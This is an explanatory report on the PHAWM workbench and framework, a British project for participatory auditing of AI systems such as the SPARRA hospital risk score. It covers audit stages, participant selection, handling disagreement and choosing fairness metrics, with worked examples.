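# The PHAWM workbench for participatory auditing of predictive and generative AI

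## What the PHAWM workbench is and how much of it has been released

The PHAWM workbench is free software for auditing AI applications. It guides people with no AI expertise through an audit and records what they enter. PHAWM stands for Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies, a research project of seven British universities, led by the University of Glasgow. The project released the workbench on 18 February 2026, along with a framework of written guidance and diagrams. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), this was the project's first public outcome. The release covers only part of what the researchers set out to build, and work continues until March 2028.

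An audit is a systematic, documented check of a system against stated criteria. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from recruitment. Wilson and Caliskan took identical CVs, changed only the names to suggest different ethnicities and genders, and had a system rank them against a job description. They counted the system as biased if it consistently favoured some groups. The researchers chose that criterion, whereas in participatory auditing the people who use a system or are affected by it choose the criteria and judge the system themselves. For instance, a patient might require a hospital risk score to be as accurate for people who rarely see a doctor as for everyone else.

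The project covers both predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI outputs a score, a class or a ranking. For example, SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates how likely a person is to enter hospital as an emergency in-patient within the next year. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, such as a summary of a historical manuscript. An auditor can compare a SPARRA score with what later happened to the patient, but there is usually no single correct summary to compare a generated one with.

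The project's vocabulary has changed. Its title uses "harm", but O'Hara (2025) avoids that word as too subjective and instead uses "event" for something an AI application triggers that may affect someone positively or negatively. "Impact" is a plainer word for the same thing. A metric is a defined way of measuring whether, or how strongly, an impact occurs.

*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of an audit from ISO 19011, an international standard for auditing management systems. The definition requires independence and an objective evaluation of the evidence. Participatory auditing fits it imperfectly, because participants judge from their own concerns and experience, and the organisation that starts the audit may have built the system.

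### The gap in existing audit tools

Many audit tools existed before PHAWM. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners from technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and charities, and the latest version of their survey covers 435 tools. An earlier version covers 390, most of them for setting and managing standards (184 tools, many of them statements of principle without software) or analysing a model's performance (116). Only 43 helped auditors discover harms, 13 supported advocacy for change after an audit, and two helped communicate the results. The earlier version lists six methods for setting standards jointly with affected people.

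The interviews supported this finding. Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that they could not identify harms thoroughly without involving the people a system affects, but often lacked tools for doing so. They also worried about "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show or exploits their unpaid effort. The survey is itself biased, since the researchers searched in English and found mostly Western tools. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a talk based on the same 35 interviews, adds that even the evaluation tools often work in only one language and do not account for the context in which people use a system.

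PHAWM focuses on the neglected stages, where people without technical training can contribute most. Rezk and colleagues mention another project that works on these stages, WeAudit, which helps individual users document harms they see in image generators and turns their findings into reports for practitioners. PHAWM has a wider scope because it covers predictive as well as generative systems and also has participants define the metrics.

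Auditors also complained in the interviews about getting data, which was their biggest difficulty and is harder for a tool like this to solve. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one of them told Ojewale and colleagues. Audits from inside an organisation get better access, but the same study warns that they can produce false assurance. An organisation that opens its own system to a participatory audit may make data easier to get without removing the risk of false assurance.

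### The project and its four use cases

Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, funds PHAWM as one of three large "Keystone" projects that share £12 million. PHAWM's share is £3.5 million according to The Data Lab's *£3.5 million participatory AI auditing project to empower sector stakeholders* (2024), but £3.4 million according to Responsible AI UK's webinar notice *In Conversation with* (November 2024). Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow's School of Computing Science leads the project, which also involves King's College London and the universities of Edinburgh, Sheffield, Stirling, Strathclyde and York.

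Responsible AI UK's award page, *PHAWM*, gives the project's dates as 1 March 2024 to 31 March 2028, whereas Di Campli San Vito and colleagues count 47 months from May 2024, which ends in the same month. The team grew over time. The Data Lab reported 25 researchers and 23 partner organisations in May 2024. By April 2025 the project had 20 academics, 14 postdoctoral researchers, five PhD students and 25 partners, and by February 2026 Glasgow reported more than 30 researchers and 28 partners. The Digital Humanities Institute's undated project description, *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies*, lists 21 academics and only 15 partners. It probably dates from an early stage, since it also lists ways partners could contribute.

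The systems to audit come from four use cases, and the health case has two of them. One is SPARRA, whose scores public bodies calculate every month for about 80% of people living in Scotland. Experts have found bias in SPARRA, according to Responsible AI UK, but the detailed dataset is not public, which makes it harder for outsiders to audit the system. The other is the School Attachment Monitor, a prototype that analyses recordings of children during a storytelling task to help identify those with insecure attachment to their caregivers. The recordings raise privacy problems, and there is no agreement on which labels are correct.

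In the media content case, the project works with the search company Istella on fairness in search results and uses Jigsaw, a public dataset that developers have used to detect hate speech. The cultural heritage case covers AI-written descriptions and summaries of historical collections, with material from the National Library of Scotland, the Museum Data Service and the David Livingstone Birthplace. The risks include invented facts and lost historical context. The fourth case, collaborative content generation, covers Wikipedia articles that editors write with AI, especially in languages with few editors. Arabic is the fifth most spoken language in the world, but Responsible AI UK says the Arabic Wikipedia has a tenth as many articles as the English edition and fewer than 4,000 editors. Errors in these articles can spread further because developers train new models on Wikipedia.

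The health and cultural heritage cases came first, and the other two were due to start later in 2025. The University of Glasgow says the released tool and framework came out of co-design workshops with stakeholders in those first two areas. There is therefore less evidence that they suit search engines, hate speech filters and Wikipedia articles.

### What the researchers promised and what they released

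The Digital Humanities Institute's description has the fullest list of intended functions. The team planned to explore interfaces that explain models, outcomes and measures, including the trade-offs between measures. It also planned to develop new fairness measures and privacy-preserving algorithms, and to look for ways to involve many people while guarding against malicious participants. Training and a certification framework would follow. Stumpf told The Data Lab in 2024 that a "fully-featured workbench" would exist by the end of the project, so the team could still deliver any function missing in February 2026 on time.

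The release supports a four-stage process. An organisation describes its system, invites participants, lets them set criteria and grade the system, and then collects the results for an action plan. The table compares each early promise with the public descriptions of the release.

| Promised at the outset | Released in February 2026 | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces that explain models, outcomes, measures and trade-offs | Guidance for describing the system in plain language and for creating metrics | Explanations of how a model reaches its outputs; displays of trade-offs between metrics |
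| New fairness measures | Help for participants in defining their own metrics | A new fairness measure inside the workbench |
| Privacy-preserving algorithms | None described | Any such algorithm in use |
| Protection against malicious participants | Participation by invitation | Checks for false or coordinated entries |
| Training | In development | A complete training programme |
| Route to certification | "Support for certification" in development | What a certificate would cover and who would issue it |

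Trade-offs may be the most consequential gap. In an audit of a hospital risk score, one participant might want it to miss as few patients as possible, while another wants few false alarms. Lowering the score at which doctors step in would miss fewer patients but cause more false alarms. The workbench gives the application a pass or fail on each participant's own criteria, so the conflict would appear as one pass and one fail. Before acting, an organisation would still need to know how meeting one criterion affects the other. In its description, the Digital Humanities Institute treats such conflicts as a central research challenge, along with "fairwashing", the choice of a measure that makes a system look fair. Letting participants pick the metrics offers some defence against fairwashing, since the organisation no longer chooses alone.

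Responsible AI UK lists a 2025 paper on fairness measures, *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, among PHAWM's publications, but none of the release notices links it to the software. Privacy-preserving methods would matter most in cases like SPARRA, where participants cannot see the underlying records. In principle, they could be used to test a participant's criterion on patient data without exposing anyone's file.

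Inviting participants gives some protection against malicious ones, because strangers cannot join and flood an audit with false entries. It also lets the organisation decide whose judgement counts, so one that wanted to pass the audit could leave out its most likely critics.

The plans for certification have varied. In 2024 Stumpf described a route towards certifying "AI solutions", meaning the audited products. The Digital Humanities Institute describes a certification framework for participatory auditing itself. The February 2026 announcement offers support for certification to help organisations adopt the auditing tools. Certificates for products, audit procedures and trained auditors would each need different evidence, and the project has not yet settled publicly which it means.

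Training is closer to being put into practice. The Data Lab, an innovation centre at the University of Edinburgh, is responsible for sharing the training materials. One HealthTech's *Building Trustworthy AI* advertised a two-hour session in Edinburgh for 4 June 2026, in which members of the PHAWM team would introduce the workbench and guide participants in examining an existing AI system.

### The software

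Little technical information about the workbench is public. Glasgow calls it open-source but does not name the licence, which would determine whether others may alter the code or build it into a commercial product. Neither the announcement nor the notices from Sheffield, Stirling and Strathclyde give a version number or an address for a code repository. University of Stirling's *PHAWM publicity* (2026) credits Penny Johnston with much of the implementation work. Kathryn Simpson and Emily O'Hara of Sheffield led work on the framework, which the project also calls the methodology.

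It is also unclear where the workbench runs. Glasgow describes both tool and framework as free to download from the project's website, as does the University of Strathclyde's *Free tool launched to make AI safer and more trustworthy*. The University of Sheffield's version of *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* and One HealthTech both call the workbench an "online tool". Both descriptions could be true of a web application that an organisation installs on its own server. The location matters for sensitive audits, because patients' accounts of their own care would leave the health service if the workbench ran on the project's server, but need not if it were installed locally. Judging by the four stages, the workbench holds at least a description of the system and the participants' impacts, metrics and grades. None of the four universities explains in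 its notice where the workbench stores this data, for how long, or who can read it.

The later notices show no sign of a second release. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), dated 2 April, describes the researchers as still working on a comprehensive framework. It also reports that participants in the health workshops felt constrained by a choice between pass and fail and wanted a third option. The February announcement mentions only the two grades. The underlying study, *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* by Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues (2026), found that people needed particular help with measuring impacts, so how well the software guides them matters a good deal.

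Public descriptions of the workbench suggest that it only records judgements that people form elsewhere and does not query the audited model. They cover the information an organisation enters, the criteria participants set and the grades that follow, but do not mention connecting to a model, uploading test data or calculating anything automatically. Glasgow also presents the workbench as suitable for any AI-driven application, including off-the-shelf products that an organisation has not yet bought, which is easier to offer if the software never has to connect to the product. Rezk and colleagues built a separate search interface for their auditing workshops, which is consistent with this reading, but they held those workshops in November and December 2025, before the release, so this is weak evidence about the released version.

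If the workbench only records judgements, each grade can only be as good as the evidence participants get from the organisation or gather by trying the system themselves. By contrast, specialist toolkits such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, both in Ojewale and colleagues' survey, calculate fairness metrics from a model's outputs but don't identify which metrics matter to the people affected. An organisation auditing a system like SPARRA would probably need both kinds of tool, with a technical team to compute whatever the participants decided to measure.

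## How an organisation prepares an audit and uses its findings

A PHAWM audit has four stages. The person or organisation that starts the audit, called the audit instigator, first describes the AI system in plain language and then invites people to judge it. In the third stage, these audit participants identify the system's good and bad impacts, choose metrics for those impacts and grade the system. Finally, the instigator collects the results and can turn them into an action plan. Participants control only the third stage. The instigator chooses the participants, determines much of what they know about the system and decides what happens to their findings.

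### Describing the system

The workbench guides the instigator through writing the description, which the University of Glasgow wants to be accessible and non-technical. For the hospital risk score SPARRA, the description would presumably cover what the score predicts, which records feed into it, who sees it and what a doctor might do differently because of it. It should also mention what the data leave out. In the project's SPARRA workshops, people wanted to use income or employment status to check the scores of patients with little access to resources. But Di Campli San Vito and colleagues point out that SPARRA uses neither and that the underlying data don't include them. Participants who don't know this may set a criterion that nobody can check.

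The workshop participants asked for a great deal of information, from privacy policies to detailed performance data, while the researchers worried about overwhelming people who lack technical knowledge. The instigator therefore has to leave things out of the description, and audit participants with no other source can't tell what is missing. An organisation that wanted to pass the audit could report a low overall error rate and omit a much higher one for a particular group. It could also omit the higher rate unintentionally, if its developers never measured the groups separately.

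The task depends on who built the system. A hospital that developed its own risk score can ask its developers which data they used and where the score does badly, and it can change the model after the audit. A hospital that is considering a commercial product has to rely mostly on the seller's documents and whatever trial the seller allows, so its description of the system may repeat claims it can't verify. However, a buyer has less reason than a developer to defend the system, and can still decide not to buy it.

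A buyer can also try the product on its own work. In *Example Questions for Workshop Participants*, a PHAWM discussion guide for cultural heritage staff, participants imagine deciding whether to adopt a generative tool that writes metadata, the catalogue information about an item. They first agree on what metadata they need and for whom, and write prompts to produce it. They then discuss how to assess the tool and what they would need to know, such as the relevant policies or the organisation's objectives. This order makes sense for a purchase because a seller's general performance figures may not apply to a particular collection, such as one of nineteenth-century letters.

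British buyers have a further reason to audit before signing a contract. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. An audit could show buyers what they would be taking on while they can still negotiate, though it would not move the liability back to the developer.

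### The decision diagram and access to the system

Before the release, *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* (O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, 2025) presented a prototype of the framework as a clickable decision diagram meant for both instigators and auditors. They follow its branches to a series of steps, such as identifying an event, analysing outputs and completing reports. Clicking on a step opens supporting documents, and hovering over a technical term shows its definition.

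The diagram branches first on whether the system is predictive or generative, because they raise different concerns. Auditors would look mainly for bias and unfairness in a risk score, and for misinformation or offensive content in a text generator. The diagram then branches on the auditors' level of access to the system, which can be transparent, translucent or opaque. O'Hara and colleagues do not define these levels in the paper. The names suggest a scale like the one software testers use, from "white box" (the tester can see everything inside) to "black box" (only inputs and outputs). On that reading, auditors could make roughly the following checks.

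| Access | What auditors have | Checks on a hospital risk score | Checks on a tool that summarises manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Inputs and outputs | Enter two invented patients who differ in one detail and compare their scores | Compare summaries with the manuscripts; repeat a prompt to see if the summary changes |
| Translucent | Also some documentation, such as a list of the input data or the developer's test results | Find out whether the score uses a given fact about patients; read the error rates that the developer reports | Find out which model the tool uses and how the developer tested it |
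| Transparent | Also the model, code and data | Recalculate error rates for any group that the data identify | Search the training data for biased or unreliable sources; change the tool's settings and test it again |

People without technical training could do most of the opaque checks themselves, but they would usually need a data scientist for the transparent ones. Better access therefore makes participants more dependent on experts, who may work for the instigator, even though it lets auditors verify more.

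A single scale also doesn't separate access to the model from access to data, a distinction that matters for many of the criteria participants are likely to set. In the earlier example, a patient wants equal accuracy for people who rarely see a doctor. To check this, an auditor needs past scores, a record of who later entered hospital, and some measure of how often each patient saw a doctor, but doesn't need to look inside the model. An auditor with the complete code but no patient records could not check the criterion. For outsiders auditing SPARRA, the closed dataset is probably the more serious obstacle.

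How much access participants get to the system is partly the instigator's choice. An organisation that built its own system can usually give them full access but doesn't have to. If it built the system on top of a commercial model, it may not have full access itself. When an instigator offers only documentation, participants could reasonably ask whether it can't give more access or has chosen not to.

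O'Hara and colleagues refined the diagram in workshops with groups including health service users, parents and librarians. They describe it as early-stage and leave testing to future work, so the paper contains no evidence that it helps non-experts audit better. They also planned to integrate it with the online workbench. The diagram may well have survived in the released framework, since Simpson and O'Hara later led the work on it, but neither Glasgow nor the University of Sheffield mentions the diagram or the three access levels in announcing the release.

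### Choosing the participants

According to Glasgow's announcement, instigators should invite both the users of a system and the people its decisions will affect. For a hospital risk score, that means doctors and patients. The patients are the decision subjects, the people about whom a system makes or informs a decision.

Companies seldom involve people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared 56 guidance documents on responsible AI with what practitioners do. They surveyed 130 AI practitioners, asking most questions about one system each person had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. In the survey, 32% reported that their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Roughly two-thirds or more of the respondents whose systems affected non-users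 therefore hadn't involved them. For the general public, 28% reported an effect and 4% had involved them.

Kallina and colleagues found no significant evidence that respondents were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. However, only about 14 respondents had involved non-users, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also recruited through their own networks and an online panel, so the exact percentages may not hold across the industry. But the gap is large, and a possible reason is who decides whom to involve. Respondents most often named the development team (44%), senior executives (35%) and the legal team (35%). If the same people choose participants for a PHAWM audit, they may well invite the customers and experts they already talk to.

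Research projects that aim to be participatory show a milder version of the same imbalance. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how such projects recruit participants, lists 24 papers that involved people who use a system's decisions and 14 that involved people subject to those decisions.

PHAWM's own recruitment shows what a more serious effort takes. For the SPARRA workshops, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues advertised through posters, social media and the mailing lists of local community organisations. They chose 12 of 96 prospective participants, aiming for diversity and giving priority to people from under-represented and marginalised groups. Each received £40 per two-hour workshop. Ten came back for the second workshop and nine for the third, so the payments totalled £1,240, which most organisations that can afford an AI system could also afford.

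An instigator that used the same freedom to pick likely supporters would be engaging in the "participation-washing" that practitioners described to Ojewale and colleagues. O'Hara and colleagues say their process avoids this by "embedding user agency", citing workshops in which intended users helped to refine the diagram. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that experts designed the method alone, but it doesn't address what happens when another organisation uses the method, chooses convenient participants and ignores what they find. The practitioners in Ojewale and colleagues' study wanted fair pay and a role for affected people in developing systems as well as auditing them, and a diagram can't guarantee either.

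The public descriptions of the framework include few limits on the instigator. They mention no minimum number of decision subjects and no outside body that checks the description or the list of participants. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines an independent auditor as one who can reach a conclusion without pressure from those who develop, operate, fund or manage the system. PHAWM participants meet part of this standard because they set their own criteria and can fail the system on them. Employees who audit their employer's system are more exposed to such pressure, especially if their manager can see which grades they gave.

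An instigator that wanted to reduce its influence could ask a patient group or community organisation to choose some of the participants. It could also let participants question the developers directly, and it could publish the description for outsiders to correct. The framework may already recommend such steps, but the instigator would still decide whether to follow them.

### When participants disagree

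The choice of participants can strongly affect an audit's overall pass rate. In an invented example, a hospital audits a risk score with six members of staff and two patients, who together set 20 criteria. The staff set 14, mostly about whether the score saves time and is easy to read, and the system passes them all. The patients set the other six, about whether the score is accurate for people like them and whether they can challenge it, and the system fails them all. The overall pass rate is 70%, which does not show that all the failures are on the patients' criteria.

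If the hospital had invited four more patients, and each had set three similar criteria that the system also failed, the pass rate would have fallen to 14 out of 32, or about 44%, though the system was the same. Averaging the pass rates of the two groups would give 50% with or without the extra patients. If the hospital instead required the system to satisfy each group separately, the system would fail either way. The results of these two rules depend less on how many people the hospital invites from each group, but someone still has to decide what the groups are. For instance, patients who rarely see a doctor might need to count as a separate group.

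Counting criteria also gives them all the same weight. In O'Hara and colleagues' scheme, auditors can rate the likelihood and magnitude of each event, which would let the hospital give a missed emergency more weight than a confusing screen. But staff and patients may disagree about the ratings too, so weighting would not settle every conflict.

Glasgow's announcement doesn't explain how the workbench handles such disagreement. The application receives a pass or fail "based on the audit criteria set by each participant", which could mean one grade per criterion or one per participant. In the example, one grade per participant would give six passes and two fails. The announcement doesn't mention an overall grade or a rule for combining the separate grades.

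Keeping the grades separate has some merit, because a single figure of 70% would hide the patients' failures. But it leaves the instigator to decide whose failures matter most. Discussion among the participants might help, and Di Campli San Vito and colleagues envisage people auditing collectively as well as individually. The staff in the example may simply not have thought of the patients' criteria, and might accept them once they heard them.

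### Acting on the results

A useful action plan for the hospital would start with the six failed criteria, name a change and a person responsible for each, and set a date for checking again. If the hospital built the score itself, it could retrain the model or tell doctors not to rely on it for certain patients. If it was still deciding whether to buy the score, it could ask the seller for improvements or choose another product.

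Sometimes the first step will be to gather evidence. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues found that existing data could not measure some of the harms that participants raised, and they suggest that developers may have to collect more. For SPARRA, this could mean linking health records to information about income, which would create a privacy risk. An action plan would have to weigh that risk against the value of knowing whether the score works worse for poorer patients.

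According to Glasgow, instigators "can" use what they learn to develop action plans. The announcement mentions no duty to do so, to publish the results or to reply to the participants. Experience in industry suggests that this is a weakness. Nearly half of the ten practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that getting their organisation to act on stakeholders' input was a key challenge. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group but found that management cared about the possible bad press. The same interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Organisations that volunteer for a participatory audit may be more receptive, but some will already have bought or built the system and will not welcome a reason to change it. An instigator could partly commit itself by promising in advance to respond publicly to every failed criterion, including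 those it does not intend to act on.

The project often refers to the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, but makes only modest claims about it. Glasgow says that the workbench should help support the aims of regulations like the Act, and Di Campli San Vito and colleagues cite the Act as highlighting the need for regular assessment. Neither identifies a legal duty that a PHAWM audit would fulfil or a legal consequence of failing the audit. Kallina and colleagues quote the Act's passage about promoting "stakeholders' participation" in the design of AI systems as an example of wording too general for developers to apply without further guidance.

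In the UK, where most of the systems in PHAWM's first two use cases would operate, the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many existing laws may apply to some AI systems, but no single body co-ordinates their regulation. If a system failed a patient's criterion in a way that exposed discrimination, the hospital might therefore have to act under existing law, but it could probably choose whether to act on a complaint about a confusing display.

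## How participants audit a predictive system

To audit a predictive system, a participant first names an impact, such as a patient getting help too late because a risk score was too low. The participant then rates how likely and how severe that impact is, chooses a metric for it, sets the threshold the system must meet and gives a verdict. In PHAWM's workshops on two health-related systems, SPARRA and the School Attachment Monitor (SAM), people without AI expertise named impacts fairly easily but found it hard to work out how to measure them.

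### The two systems and the people who audited them

Unlike the hospital risk score SPARRA, SAM is still a prototype. It is meant to help child psychologists and psychiatrists understand the bonds between children aged 5 to 9 and their caregivers. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues write in their 2025 workshop paper that it uses videos of children doing a storytelling task, whereas the University of Glasgow says it analyses the children's speech. Both could be right, since videos include sound, but an auditor would need to know whether SAM also analyses the images. If it analyses speech, a parent might ask whether it works for a child with a stammer or a strong accent, and if it also analyses the images, whether it works for a child with a physical disability.

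Twelve people aged 20 to 74 took part in the SPARRA workshops between 24 October and 18 December 2024. In the first workshop, they discussed when to audit a system, who should do it and what information auditors would need. They also listed SPARRA's impacts and invented profiles of typical auditors. In the second, they rated seven harms and tried to devise metrics, and in the third, they sketched screens for an auditing tool. The 2025 paper doesn't report any metrics calculated from patient data, so the workshops are better evidence of how people plan an audit than of how well they carry one out.

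The 2026 paper by Di Campli San Vito and colleagues covers both SPARRA and SAM and draws on workshops with 17 people, whom Glasgow describes as patient representatives, teachers and parents. They probably include many of the 12 people from the earlier SPARRA workshops, though Glasgow doesn't confirm this. The top harm from those workshops reappears almost word for word in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 paper. Only five people audited SAM if all 12 are among the 17, or eight if only the nine who came to the last SPARRA workshop are. In either case, the 2026 findings about SPARRA would not be an independent check on the earlier ones.

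The consultancy's summary is more detailed than Glasgow's account but less reliable. For example, it reports that participants uncovered zero new harms and then describes several harms they raised. Its counts are therefore only a rough guide.

### When to audit, and who should do it

The SPARRA participants wanted audits to be continuous, with particular attention before release and at every major change. According to Glasgow, all the volunteers in the larger group felt strongly that affected people should take part, ideally from the design stage onwards.

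Participants who audit a system at the design stage can't measure its performance, because it hasn't been built yet, but they could still name impacts and decide what they would want to measure. Doing so might reveal a gap in the data while it is still easy to fix. Once the developers had built a model, they could test it on records from earlier years, for which they already know who entered hospital.

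The 12 SPARRA participants created 17 auditor personas, and the stakeholders they wanted to involve ranged from the general public to regulators and the people who run the process. Most were external to the organisation. In OwnYourAI's counts for the 2026 paper, participants proposed domain experts as auditors 26 times and the general public twice. If these counts are right, participants who wanted affected people to have a place in audits still mostly pictured an auditor as someone with professional knowledge. These views may be compatible, since a GP or a teacher can be a domain expert without knowing anything about AI.

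Participants asked for data on performance, as well as policies on sustainability, transparency and how an organisation may deploy the system. They also wanted a clear explanation of the system's aims and of who was running the audit. Knowing who was running it would help them decide how far to trust the other information, particularly when the audit instigator sells the system or has already paid for it.

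### Naming an impact

The SPARRA participants identified impacts by filling in a matrix of who the scores would affect and whether each effect was good or bad. The facilitators then consolidated the bad effects into a list of seven harms. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues found that participants could express harms relatively easily, "but perhaps not very precisely and concisely".

Harms need to be stated precisely because someone later has to measure them. Participants gave their highest rating to this harm: "Inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access can lead to untimely diagnoses". This is much more useful to an auditor than "SPARRA is biased" because it identifies a group, a fault in the system and a consequence for the patient. The wording comes from the consolidated list, so it isn't evidence that participants would have been this precise without the facilitators. "Resource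 access" is also vague. It could mean access to money, transport or a nearby surgery, and each would require different data.

Participants also raised harms that an accuracy check would miss. For SAM, OwnYourAI lists the stigmatisation of families and overreliance on results without context. A correct result could still stigmatise a family, and a psychologist could rely too heavily on a model that is usually right, perhaps more readily than on a less accurate one. To measure these harms, an auditor would have to ask families about their experience or observe how psychologists use the results. People without technical training seem to have most to add on harms like these. Eva Fringi, one of the 2026 paper's first authors, told Glasgow that participants sometimes raised issues that the developers didn't seem to have considered.

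Researchers have published many taxonomies of AI harms, and the SPARRA participants said that having one would help. But in the 2026 paper, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues report that participants gave examples of impacts that current taxonomies of risks and harms don't consider. Benefits are an obvious gap, because these taxonomies cover only risks and harms. If an auditing tool made participants choose from an existing list, they couldn't record impacts that weren't on it.

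OwnYourAI reports that participants found a taxonomy useful as a "thinking tool" that they could expand, including with positive impacts. For example, participants could first list the impacts they can think of, then look at the taxonomy for any they had missed. If they saw the taxonomy first, they might just work through its headings.

The matrix in the first SPARRA workshop had a place for good effects, but only the bad ones went forward for rating and measurement, as the researchers had originally planned. Glasgow reports that participants were keen to capture the benefits too. In OwnYourAI's counts, a positive impact on care is the most frequent category, with six mentions compared with four for misuse.

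Recording benefits is useful because removing a harm can also remove a benefit. A health service could avoid inaccurate scores for patients with low access to resources by no longer scoring them, but those patients would then lose any early help that a high score would have brought. A participant can also turn a benefit into a criterion that the system can fail, for instance that doctors contact a certain share of high-risk patients before an emergency.

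### Rating likelihood and severity

In the second workshop, ten participants rated each of the seven harms for likelihood and impact. They rated the harm about inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access clearly highest and the other six close together. With so few raters, small differences among those six probably mean little. The ratings were a reason to prioritize the top harm, but not a strong reason to drop any of the others.

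The question "How likely is this?" may partly explain the tight clustering, because it has at least two sensible readings when a harm affects a minority. Suppose SPARRA underestimated the risk for half the patients with low resource access, and these patients made up a tenth of the population. The harm would affect 5% of all patients but 50% of the group. One participant could reasonably call it unlikely and another very likely, and their average rating would hide their agreement about the system. Asking separately how many people are in the group and how often the harm happens within it would avoid this.

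The ranking of harms also depends on whether the two ratings are added or multiplied. For example, a participant might rate a data leak 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and an inaccurate score 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity. Adding the ratings gives 7 for both harms, while multiplying gives 10 for the leak and 12 for the inaccurate score. Neither rule is obviously correct, so an auditing tool that ranks harms should let participants see the separate ratings and change the order after discussing it.

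Severity is harder to rate on someone else's behalf. SAM's decision subjects are children aged 5 to 9, but the workshop participants were adults. Parents can speak for their children on most things, but a result of insecure attachment may also reflect on the parent. A parent could therefore give more weight to stigma and less to early help than the child would if old enough to judge.

### Choosing a metric

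Participants had the most difficulty at this step. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues found that participants needed considerable time to develop metrics and often found it hard to relate them directly to the harms. Participants mainly considered simple metrics such as parity, which compares a figure for two groups. For the top-rated harm, they proposed comparing the average SPARRA score of patients with low resource access with that of other patients. They assumed that the first group's records contain too little data to produce accurate scores.

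In an invented example, 1,000 patients with low access to resources have a mean predicted risk of 18%, and 1,000 other patients have a mean of 24%. A participant decides that the two means may differ by at most five percentage points. They differ by six, so the system fails on this metric.

Over the following year, 270 of the low-access patients and 240 of the others have an emergency hospital admission. A mean risk of 18% implies about 180 admissions among the 1,000 low-access patients, so SPARRA underestimates the total by 90, a third of the actual number. For the others, the average prediction is exactly right. In this case the system should fail the parity metric, because it underestimates risk only for the low-access group.

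The metric doesn't use the admissions. If only 180 of the low-access patients had entered hospital, the system would still have failed by the same margin, even though the scores would have been right on average for both groups and the gap would have reflected a real difference in risk. Conversely, if both groups had a mean score of 24% but 330 of the low-access patients entered hospital, the system would pass with a perfect result while underestimating that group's admissions by 90.

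A better metric for this harm subtracts a group's mean predicted risk from the share of the group that entered hospital. The table applies both metrics to the three invented cases, with a five-point limit for both. In all three cases, the other patients have a mean score of 24% and 240 of them enter hospital.

| Mean score, low-access patients | Low-access patients admitted | Gap between the groups' mean scores | Actual minus predicted, low-access patients |
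|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 270 of 1,000 | 6 points: fail | 9 points: fail |
| 18% | 180 of 1,000 | 6 points: fail | 0 points: pass |
| 24% | 330 of 1,000 | 0 points: pass | 9 points: fail |

Comparing predictions with admissions measures the inaccuracy directly and is no harder to explain than parity, but averages can hide errors that cancel out. If SPARRA gave half of the low-access patients a risk of 6% and the other half 30%, when the true figure was 18% for everyone, the mean would be right but every score would be off by 12 points. An auditor should therefore also compare predictions with admissions separately for patients with low, medium and high scores. A high score can also look too high in hindsight because it led a doctor to take action that kept the patient out of hospital. Neither metric shows whether diagnoses came late, which would require data on when patients were diagnosed.

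Both metrics also require the auditor to know who has low access to resources, but SPARRA's data don't include income or employment status, the proxies that participants wanted. An auditor with patients' postcodes could instead use the average deprivation of their neighbourhoods, though this would misclassify poor people in prosperous areas, who may be the patients that services overlook.

Participants cannot check SAM's results against a later event, such as a hospital admission, and experts can disagree about a child's attachment. The best available metric may be how often SAM agrees with trained assessors, alongside how often those assessors agree with each other.

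### Help with metrics

Fringi told Glasgow that participants struggled to work out on their own how to measure impacts, but responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of how others had used metrics. In the earlier SPARRA workshops, participants had asked for examples and detailed definitions. The evidence for definitions is weaker because it shows only that participants wanted them. The good response to prompts and examples doesn't establish that participants ended up with better metrics, either. Researchers could test this by giving the support to only some participants and having experts judge the results without knowing which group produced them.

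Examples may also steer people. Before asking for new metrics in the second SPARRA workshop, the facilitators introduced the measures already used to assess the system's performance and fairness. Parity is a common idea in that field, so participants may have chosen it because it was familiar by then and not because it suited the harm. A few prompts might have exposed the problem:

- Could the system fail this metric even if nobody suffered the harm?
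- Could it pass although many people did?
- Do the data contain everything needed to calculate it?

A participant doesn't need any statistics to understand these questions, though answering them for SPARRA might take some help from a data scientist.

Participants also wanted the software to let them attach each metric to a harm, see its result in a simple chart, and get an overview of all the metrics and the audit's progress. They also wanted more information about the data behind each result. This seems particularly important because a chart of SPARRA's accuracy for "low-income patients" would look equally convincing whether it used real incomes or guesses based on postcodes.

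### Setting a threshold

Participants wanted to define effective performance themselves, and therefore to set the threshold for a pass. A metric doesn't come with a threshold, and the choice of threshold can decide the result. In the invented example, raising the limit on the gap in mean scores from five points to seven would have turned a fail into a pass.

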